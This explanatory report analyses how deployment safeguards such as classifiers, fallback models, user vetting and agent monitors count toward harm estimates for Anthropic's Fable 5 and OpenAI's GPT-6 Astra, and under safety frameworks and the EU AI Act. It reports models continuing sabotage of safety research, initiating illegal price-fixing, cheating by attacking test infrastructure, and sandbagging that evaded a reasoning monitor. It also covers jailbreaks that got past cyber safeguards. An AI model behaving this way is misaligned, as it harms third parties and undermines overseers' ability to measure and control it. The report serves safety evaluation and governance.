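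Anthropic's definition of misaligned behaviour includes cooperating with a user who wants to do harm, and Fable 5's classifiers were built to change how often that happens. In a smaller audit with safeguards on, an investigator model tried to elicit misuse in about 440 sessions per product. Requests fell back to Opus in more than half of the Fable transcripts, compared with fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions, and Fable 5 seemed less open to misuse than Opus 4.8. So "similar" alignment describes the weights well but understates how well the service handles requests that the classifiers flag.

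Fable 5 did better than its own fallback model, Opus 4.8, which is slightly odd. Fable 5 may handle the unflagged requests better than Opus 4.8 does, or switching models may disrupt a manipulative conversation. A test that recorded which model gave each harmful answer could distinguish these explanations.

Sending a request to Opus 4.8 can also change an agent's behaviour in ways unrelated to the classifiers' purpose. AISI gave several models transcripts in which an agent had already begun to sabotage AI safety research. A pre-release version of Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. Neither model started sabotage on its own. When a classifier interrupts an agent session, the user may therefore get a model that is less likely to continue bad behaviour. Nobody designed the fallback for this, and the benefit would disappear if Anthropic chose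 a fallback model that was as likely as Mythos 5 to continue.

The classifiers don't help with misbehaviour outside the subjects they cover. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending business in competition with other models. Fable 5 was the only one to initiate price-fixing, which it described as unethical and illegal before going ahead. No request in these tests fell back to Opus 4.8. The result therefore reflects the weights and should also apply to Mythos 5, even though Andon Labs tested Fable 5 with its safeguards. Checking the log for fallbacks is an easy way to find out whether a test of Fable 5 also included responses from Opus 4.8.

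Releasing a model to the public changes the harm estimate even where the weights behave identically. For Fable 5, Anthropic added the risks that the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within governments, neither of which it had considered for the restricted Mythos Preview. In the formula, q stays the same, but n includes new situations.

Anthropic ran its agent tests, such as attempts to plant hidden instructions, only on Mythos 5, so that it wouldn't confuse the safeguards' interventions with the model's responses. The LessWrong review calls this a methodological mistake because customers need to know how safe the product is in practice. Testing only Mythos 5 is right for measuring q, but Fable 5's customers also need the result with safeguards on. Since the same weights are available in both forms, Anthropic could run both tests and report the difference.

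### Safeguards that users couldn't see

One of Fable 5's launch safeguards was designed to make the model less effective without telling the user, instead of switching to Opus 4.8. Anthropic wanted to stop other companies from using the model to speed up their own frontier AI development, which it considers a safety risk. According to the original system card, quoted by the software and AI blogger Willison (2026), the service would weaken the model by modifying the prompt, steering its activations, or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of parameters. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

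After strong criticism, Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours, and flagged requests of this type now visibly fall back to an Opus model. The LessWrong review accepts that secrecy had a technical purpose. A visible switch shows evaders exactly which requests trigger the classifier, so the classifier has to cover more requests to work equally well. The review still considers the hidden version unacceptable, because far more than 0.03% of users would worry that the service was secretly degrading their answers. By this argument, even ten times as many visible interventions would be less disruptive.

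Hidden limits would also prevent outsiders from dividing credit between the model and its safeguards. Suppose the unmodified model can complete 70 of 100 AI development tasks, and hidden limits reduce this to 40. An outside tester would see 40 successes and 60 ordinary failures, and would underestimate the model's ability. With visible fallback, the tester can count the switches and knows which results came from Opus 4.8. Fine-tuning also makes the phrase "same weights" less accurate, because a request that triggered it would go to a version of the model with some newly trained parameters.

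### The export-control order

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both products. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same. In its tests, models such as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also found the reported vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

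Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after an approval on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

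In this account, Anthropic describes only one technical change, the new classifier, and mentions no change to the weights. As far as the public record shows, the model was the same and its deployment only slightly different when the government withdrew its order. The order had also covered Mythos 5. A better classifier on Fable 5 would have made no difference to Mythos 5, whose vetted users needed no bypass because Anthropic had already lifted their cyber safeguards.

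Anthropic's reply concerns the severity of the harm, and it is persuasive about the results in the report, because the bypass adds little if an attacker can get the same code from Haiku 4.5. The reply is weaker evidence about the technique itself, which might have produced more on a harder target. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its new model, but the public has only the company's account of the report and of CAISI's conclusions.

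The reply also reduces the credit due to the new classifier. When the classifier blocks the technique in an app, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses the request or its safeguards block it, a 99% block rate could prevent almost no harm from these requests. The classifier may prevent more harm from variations of the technique that reach stronger capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

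In a later post, Anthropic proposed a draft standard that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how much capability they add beyond what other tools can already do, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to use in an attack, and how easy they are to find. A jailbreak that adds no capability gets 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

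This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. As a rule for assigning responsibility, it has the same weakness as the removal test with two identical filters. If five companies' models all give an attacker the same help, removing any one of them would change nothing, so under this rule none of the companies is responsible for the harm.

### The cost of false positives

Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's classifiers to flag some requests that are probably benign, and calls this zone a safety margin. For cybersecurity, it distinguishes prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk uses such as penetration testing, low-risk uses such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as debugging. It tries to block the prohibited and high-risk uses, and also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk ones to avoid missing something worse. Fable 5's margin was larger than that of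 any earlier model.

Anthropic's tests of both products give an estimate of how much the fallback lowers performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of ordinary coding tasks, the new model scored 88.0% as Mythos 5 and 84.3% as Fable 5, which fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. Falling back in about a fifth of trials thus removed 3.7 points of the new model's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8. The loss may be this large because the new model's lead was greatest on tasks that resemble security work, or because switching models partway through hurt performance, though some of the difference could be chance. On SWE-bench Pro, another coding test, the two products scored almost the same, at 80.3% and 80.0%.

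These scores understate how much the classifiers hinder a business that uses the API's default setting, because the business gets a refusal where Opus 4.8 could continue on Terminal-Bench. They may overstate the effect on a typical user, who triggers the classifiers much less often.

Some users complained about unnecessary fallbacks, and the LessWrong review agrees that the classifiers, especially the one for biology, were too broad. But it defends broad filters as a temporary measure. It argues that without classifiers Anthropic trusted, the public would have had Opus 4.8 for all requests instead of about 5% of them, and would still not have had access to Mythos 5.

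The same choice of baseline affects the estimate of harm. Fable 5's classifiers may prevent a great deal of harm compared with a public release of the new model without them. But releasing Fable 5 can only add to cyber and biological misuse compared with offering only Opus 4.8, because some requests get past the classifiers. Suppose an unprotected release would lead to 100 serious misuses a year, Fable 5 to 12, and Opus 4.8 alone to 10. The classifiers should be credited with preventing 88 misuses, but releasing Fable 5 still adds 2 to the number expected with Opus 4.8 alone.

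### Retuned filters and later versions

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards sent almost all biology questions, including everyday health questions, to Opus 4.8, the fallback model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the classifier in August. Staff rewrote the rules for what it should flag, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained it. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. Questions about lab results or symptoms now usually reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model.

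The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't measure the change in harm. Suppose the old classifier rerouted 10,000 biology requests a day and the new one reroutes 1,500. If the other 8,500 are all harmless, users get better answers and expected harm stays the same. If 10 of them are attempts at dangerous work and Fable 5 helps with half, the change adds 5 harmful answers a day from the more capable model. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. The share of those requests that the classifier misses would be more useful for a harm estimate than the 85% figure.

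The fallback model for biology also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July. Anthropic found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5, but a different model, with its own capabilities and dispositions, now answers flagged biology requests. Between June 9 and August 7, the name "Fable 5" covered at least four sets of safeguards: the original one, one without the hidden limits, one with the new cyber classifier and one with the narrower biology filter. Anyone using a published test of Fable 5 with its safeguards on therefore needs to know when it was run.

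The next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are again one model. A later LessWrong review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, describes the classifiers as "superimposed" on Fable. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of its coding product should see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of this reduction comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. The new policy therefore permits much of what the June bypass had obtained from Fable 5.

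A policy change like this lowers the number of interventions even if the classifier gets no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic describes the 60% reduction both as fewer interventions and as fewer false positives, but these are different quantities. If 100 interventions include 90 false positives and 10 correct interventions, removing 60 false positives cuts interventions by 60% and false positives by 67%. Removing 54 false positives and 6 correct interventions cuts both by 60%, but six more harmful requests get through.

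Fallback also became more complicated. In most of Anthropic's benchmarks for Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 completed the flagged cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 completed the flagged biology tasks, so a single score could combine the work of three models. On the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, flagged tasks scored zero. The safeguards still lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, compared with 60.9% for Mythos 5.1.

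Anthropic is expanding the Mythos access programmes for professionals who need the blocked abilities. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted scientists a version that has looser biology safeguards but keeps the other safeguards. Each programme replaces some of the classifiers' protection with identity checks. The harm estimate therefore depends more on how well Anthropic chooses its users, which no test of the model or its filters can measure.

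Anthropic again measured alignment on the Mythos version. Its audit found that Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 on most measures, and was less likely to reach outside its test environment when given an impossible task. Anthropic still raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The increase therefore reflects less confidence in the evidence rather than worse audit results.

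Anthropic kept this arrangement in November 2026 with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the public version as the company's most capable model for technical work. For a buyer whose work involves security or biology, that description applies only to requests the classifiers allow.

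## How developers' safety frameworks count safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public because it judged that the classifiers made the release safe enough. Large developers publish rules for such judgements in safety frameworks, which state when a model needs extra safeguards and what the company must have in place before releasing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful detailed example because OpenAI applied it in September 2026 to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

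### Rating a model without its safeguards

OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, by which it means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping people with basic training make known biological weapons. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of risk, for example by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

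OpenAI's rating of a model depends on what the model can do without safeguards. OpenAI tests a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", using the strongest settings and the best available tools. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, because outsiders could do the same. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

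In practice, testers don't always have a version that never refuses, and then the rating can depend on how they count refusals. OpenAI gave Astra four tests for the High biology threshold and scored each in two ways:

| Test | Threshold | Score if refusals count as failures | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
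| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The choice matters for tacit knowledge, where Astra passes the threshold if its refusals count as successes but not if they count as failures. Leaving out the refused questions, as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio does in its own tests of Astra, would give about 86%, also above the threshold. OpenAI uses the highest score, so refusals can raise the model's capability rating but can't lower it. Some of Astra's adjusted scores are well above those of earlier models, which OpenAI attributes mostly to safety training rather than to greater ability.

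A model could also hide its abilities by answering wrongly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so these results aren't evidence that it sandbagged in the capability tests. But OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging. Under the framework, the response to sandbagging is to find a testing method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

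The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines a critical capability level as one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. The company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached such a level. For the levels that concern AI research, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use.

Anthropic used to have an explicit rule of the same kind. Under a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or store a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold but Anthropic had put the "ASL-3 Required Safeguards" in place. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level.)

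Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, contains recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and rules for periodic Risk Reports. The safety levels have moved to an appendix. Much of the counting of safeguards now happens in the Risk Reports. The report mentioned earlier, for example, treats monitoring after the event separately from measures that block an action.

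GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers the Roadmap and Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. For anyone assigning credit, a report that explains how each safeguard lowers the risk could be more informative than a rule that a model passes or fails, though outsiders can enforce a rule more easily because they can point to when the company broke it.

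### Safeguards that count toward release

Once a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways in which a planned deployment could lead to severe harm. For each one, they have to support at least one of the following claims:

| Claim | Examples of safeguards | Main term it changes | Stays with copied weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness against misuse | Refusal training, removal of dangerous knowledge | q | Yes |
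| Usage monitoring | Classifiers, human review, bans | b and n | No |
| Trust-based access | Identity checks, limits for particular users | n | No |
| Value and instruction alignment | Training the model to avoid harm and follow instructions | q | Yes |
| System oversight | Monitors for agents, human approval of actions | b | No |
| System architecture | Sandboxes, limited permissions | b or s | No |

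A further claim, that the model can't carry out the harm autonomously, is based on capability tests and needs no safeguard. The table simplifies one row, because OpenAI also lists activation steering under robustness, and a copy of the weights would not include that steering.

Since one claim can be enough, the framework would in principle allow OpenAI to release a model that never refuses if its monitoring or choice of users was good enough. It would also allow a model with no filter if the trained refusals were robust enough. OpenAI combines the evidence in a Safeguards Report, which must include an estimate of the "residual risk of severe harm". Services A and B, which cause the same harm by different routes, could both pass. This is reasonable for a release decision, but one can infer little from approval about how safe the model would be in any other deployment.

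The staff must also choose a measure of how well each safeguard works and a level it has to reach. Possible measures include the effort a red team needs for a successful attack, the time taken to fix a known jailbreak, and the number of new accounts a banned user can open without detection. OpenAI previously re-ran capability tests on the safeguarded model, but the 2025 version of its framework calls that approach "flawed". One likely reason is that a safeguarded model can fail an ordinary capability test just by refusing plainly worded requests, whereas an attacker would disguise them.

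Testing each safeguard separately can underestimate how often attacks succeed against all of them together. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that attacks succeeded against six combined safeguards more often than separate tests had predicted. OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This should help, but some requests may still be hard for both.

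OpenAI also tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks on Astra with all its safeguards running. They produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, the browser-flaw test that Anthropic also used for Fable 5. This is close to the practice that the framework abandoned, because it runs a capability test on a safeguarded model. But the jailbreaks make the test much more useful, because the result then depends on whether the safeguards withstand an attack.

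The GovAI report on technical safeguards adds a third level, governance, to the model and the deployment. Governance-level measures are the evaluations on which a developer bases its release decisions. They don't stop any harmful answers by themselves, but they can change every term in the formula for expected harm. Suppose a review finds that a filter stops only 80% of harmful answers, and the company delays the release until the filter stops 90%. In Service A, this would cut the harmful answers that reach users from 40 to 20. The better filter blocks the additional 20, but the company would have released the weaker one without the review, so under the removal rule the review and the better filter would each get full credit for those 20.

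At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the capability rating and the Safeguards Report and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO chooses, then makes the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside the company has to agree to it.

### GPT-6 Astra from rating to release

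The framework calls for rating the model first and counting the safeguards afterwards, but with Astra the two steps overlapped. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and started monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and testing.

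OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on August 18. By then it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It restarted a large run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) both confirmed the Critical rating and stated that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The release came two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

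The evidence for the rating came mostly from tests without the normal restrictions. Astra, working alone, built an attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. Experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. The security firm Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI still chose the higher rating, and the UK AISI's later test on a simulated network supports that choice.

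Safeguards entered the decision only after this. OpenAI reports evidence about both the model and the deployment, so readers can see roughly what each contributed. Without production safeguards, Astra withstood 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 41% to 8.5%. The improvement comes from the model itself, but the figures probably exaggerate it because OpenAI had the prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it somewhat less likely that Astra had simply learned the test.

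OpenAI also gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks in a setting where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This supports the alignment claim for situations like the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI surrounded the model with classifiers that can interrupt an answer, a second model that decides whether flagged content breaks the rules, and a monitor for agents that go beyond their instructions. It also restricted access. Astra's default version completed 2.4% of requests to create a demonstration exploit, while for vetted users in the Daybreak Blue programme the rate was 92%. The default version is capable of far more than 2.4%, so its low rate must be due mainly to safeguards that OpenAI can adjust for particular users.

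With Daybreak Blue, much of the protection comes from vetting users instead of blocking requests. If malicious requests succeeded at the same rates, 10,000 of them from ordinary accounts would produce 240 exploits. An attacker who took over a vetted account would need only about 261 requests to get as many. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it considered, and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security. Daybreak Blue still has restrictions. In a separate test of advanced cyber work, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests.

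One part of this decision is hard to check from outside. For a model at the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text describes safeguards for the High level only, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before that update. OpenAI paused parts of the work and added many safeguards, but its posts justify the release by the general test of sufficiency and don't set out a Critical standard against which readers could compare the safeguards. The company may have such a standard internally, since the published account summarises a longer Safeguards Report. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

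### Who tests the safeguards

In its framework, OpenAI promises outside tests of safeguards only if it decides that a deployment warrants them and "if high quality third-party testing is available". It arranged several for Astra. Four private red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack, which ordinary users can't.

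OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company then added protections against them. Its internal testers could read the model's reasoning and the confidential safeguard policies. Because these testers had more access and succeeded, the outside testers' failure is weaker evidence than it seems. But the two groups may have worked at different times or against different versions, so access may not explain the whole difference.

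SecureBio tested a version with biology safeguards on. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it missed about half as many. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Both the weights and the safeguards had changed, so it's unclear how much each contributed to these results. SecureBio has also pointed out that non-refusals vary a lot in risk.

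The UK AISI examined whether monitors could rely on Astra's written reasoning. In 93% of samples, Astra followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning. AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade a monitor, but it did not test whether Astra does so and had too little time to complete its tests of agents. In the terms used here, a newer model may lower the b of an unchanged monitor, so OpenAI can't carry over the monitor's score from the previous model.

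The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the best overall grade in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) but ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied outside testing. OpenAI has since announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Embedded assessors could test the same model with one safeguard on and off, which outsiders usually can't do.

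### The case for counting deployment safeguards

The best argument for counting safeguards is that they can block a small part of what a capable model can do while leaving the rest available to users. OpenAI's framework states that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". If only the model's own properties counted, a developer would have to remove Astra's ability to write exploits, and the defenders in Daybreak Blue would lose it too.

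Developers can also repair deployment safeguards quickly. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the bypass of Fable 5 and made the product available again within three weeks of the government's order. Adding a classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer doesn't have to repeat every test of the model's behaviour. Speed matters most for harms that need many requests, because the developer may find the jailbreak before an attacker has finished using it.

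As with Fable 5, a release that safeguards make possible can still add some harm compared with not releasing the model. Under the frameworks, developers assess whether the remaining risk is low enough, and the release doesn't have to reduce risk.

OpenAI also ranks alignment above monitoring, calling alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour by the model and monitoring an additional layer. *Path to Astra* sets the goal of aligning future models well enough that the monitors never have to act. A count of blocked actions would give such monitors no credit, though they would still be worth having in case the alignment failed.

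### When the weights leave the developer

If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, the developer's classifiers, bans and identity checks no longer apply, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Safeguards that remove knowledge from the model are more likely to last, unless someone trains the model on that material again.

With its filter, Service A gives users 20 harmful answers to 10,000 risky requests. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a criminal group steals the model, removes its refusals so that it answers 60% of such requests harmfully, and sends it 10,000 of them. This risk adds an expected 0.1 × 6,000 = 600 harmful answers, 30 times as many as the service itself gives. Halving the chance of theft would prevent an expected 300 harmful answers, while halving the number that the filter misses would prevent 10.

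Both companies' frameworks address this by pairing safeguards with security. OpenAI requires security controls for any model at the High level, and for Astra it also encrypted the stored weights and tightened limits on who can access them. Anthropic's 2025 rule applied to storing a model as well as deploying it. An estimate that credits a filter with preventing 180 harmful answers therefore assumes that the security works, and it should state how likely the security is to work.

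Developers choose whether to publish a model's weights, so a framework can address publication more directly. OpenAI lists it among the changes that can make an existing Safeguards Report inapplicable and require a new assessment. The new report could not rely on monitoring or bans, and the capability tests would have to include fine-tuning. Astra's 91.5% would then count for little, because it measures refusals that a new owner could train away.

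### Internal use

Deployment safeguards reduce harm only where the company turns them on, and a developer's own staff often work without them. OpenAI's framework sets different requirements for release and for internal use:

| Level reached | Before external release | For development and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | Safeguards against misuse, security controls | Security controls |
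| High, cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse, security controls | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment if internal use is large-scale |
| High, AI self-improvement | Security controls | Security controls |
| Critical, any category | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | The same, with development halted until a Critical standard exists |

The Hugging Face incident began in a capability test with the models "operating with reduced safeguards", according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The framework calls for such tests because it rates models without refusals. The test that decides how many safeguards a model needs is thus one of the most dangerous moments in its development, and the safeguards planned for release don't protect anyone yet.

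Based on later tests, OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, they should get credit in an estimate of harm from the public service. In an estimate for OpenAI's own research in July, their b should have been zero because they weren't running there.

OpenAI has since extended its safeguards to research. According to its August post, it had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not all training and testing with tools. It now monitors all such training and testing for models at least as capable as Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Before staff can use an Astra model widely as a coding agent, the model has to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes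 separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

These practices go further than the 2025 framework, and some are not yet covered by a formal rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says a framework for this is still in progress. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, covers externally deployed models but covers internally used ones only "in some cases". A company can drop a voluntary practice more easily than a written commitment, so estimates for future models should give voluntary practices somewhat less weight.

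### When a safeguard fails

Under OpenAI's framework, if there is reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected, the company will check the information and "review the sufficiency" of the safeguards, but it doesn't have to withdraw the model. Similarly, under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. Such wording lets companies fix small faults without shutting down a service, but it also lets them decide how long a serious fault may last.

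According to the August post, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity in internal research. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour. By November, a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This makes the last step much faster, but it doesn't shorten the time people take to notice a problem and give the order.

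The monitor on the public version of Astra can pause a conversation automatically. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before it intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent's work. Its coverage also varies by product. It isn't applied to one developer interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through a second interface, it can send an alert but can't pause the work. A single value of b for "Astra with monitoring" would be too high for customers who use the second interface.

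OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguard requirements if a competitor releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first assess that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. The reasoning resembles the earlier example, in which 70 of 100 attackers who were turned away got help elsewhere. The safeguards then prevent only 30 misuses, so relaxing them does less damage than it would if the attackers had nowhere else to go. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others' weaker safeguards to relax its own, and the safeguards would gradually stop preventing those 30 misuses as well.

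## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets duties that companies can't drop, unlike the commitments in their own safety frameworks, which they can revise. It gives different duties to the company that supplies a model, the company that builds a system on it and the organisation that uses the system. This resembles the division between model and deployment, but a model provider may count filters and access rules as well as trained behaviour when it argues that the risk from its model is acceptable.

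### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (*Article 3 Definitions*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The formula for expected harm uses the same two quantities but splits the probability into parts that different companies may control.

A *general-purpose AI model*, under the Act, displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. A *general-purpose AI system* is based on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes, as a chatbot does. Recital 97 calls models essential components of AI systems but adds that "they do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components, such as a user interface. (Recitals explain the articles of an EU law and help courts interpret them, but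 don't create duties themselves.)

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 25* reproduces the definition of a *provider* as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name or trademark, free or for payment. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

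Under the Act, a bank that builds an assistant on a model is the assistant's provider, and it also becomes the deployer when its staff use the assistant. Most people would instead say that the bank deploys the model by building the assistant. OpenAI is the provider of both its models and the ChatGPT system, so it has duties for both.

*Systemic risk* is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. CSET (2025) notes that many well-known models had already passed this threshold. Adding a filter to the service doesn't change whether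 a model passes it, because the filter doesn't change how much computation went into training.

### Duties along the value chain

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that want to build systems on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless they pose systemic risk. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, providers have 14 days to send the documentation to companies building on the model, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

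Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The risks they must assess include those that may stem from the model's development, release or use, so a provider can't meet Article 55 by examining the weights alone.

The duties for systems depend mostly on what the system is for. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether people can repay loans. Articles 9 to 15 require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep documentation and logs, give deployers instructions, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is accurate, robust and secure. The system must also pass a conformity assessment, which the provider may carry out itself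 for many uses.

Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. Some deployers, including banks that assess borrowers, must also examine the system's likely effects on fundamental rights before using it.

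Most of these high-risk duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not amend Articles 53 and 55, so the Act's duties for advanced models are now in force, while many of its duties for systems are not yet.

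Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but has to help the new provider. Under the Omnibus wording, this help includes sharing documentation and known failure modes and giving technical access for testing. A buyer could use the failure modes to find requests that the supplier's filter tends to miss, which a single block rate would not reveal.

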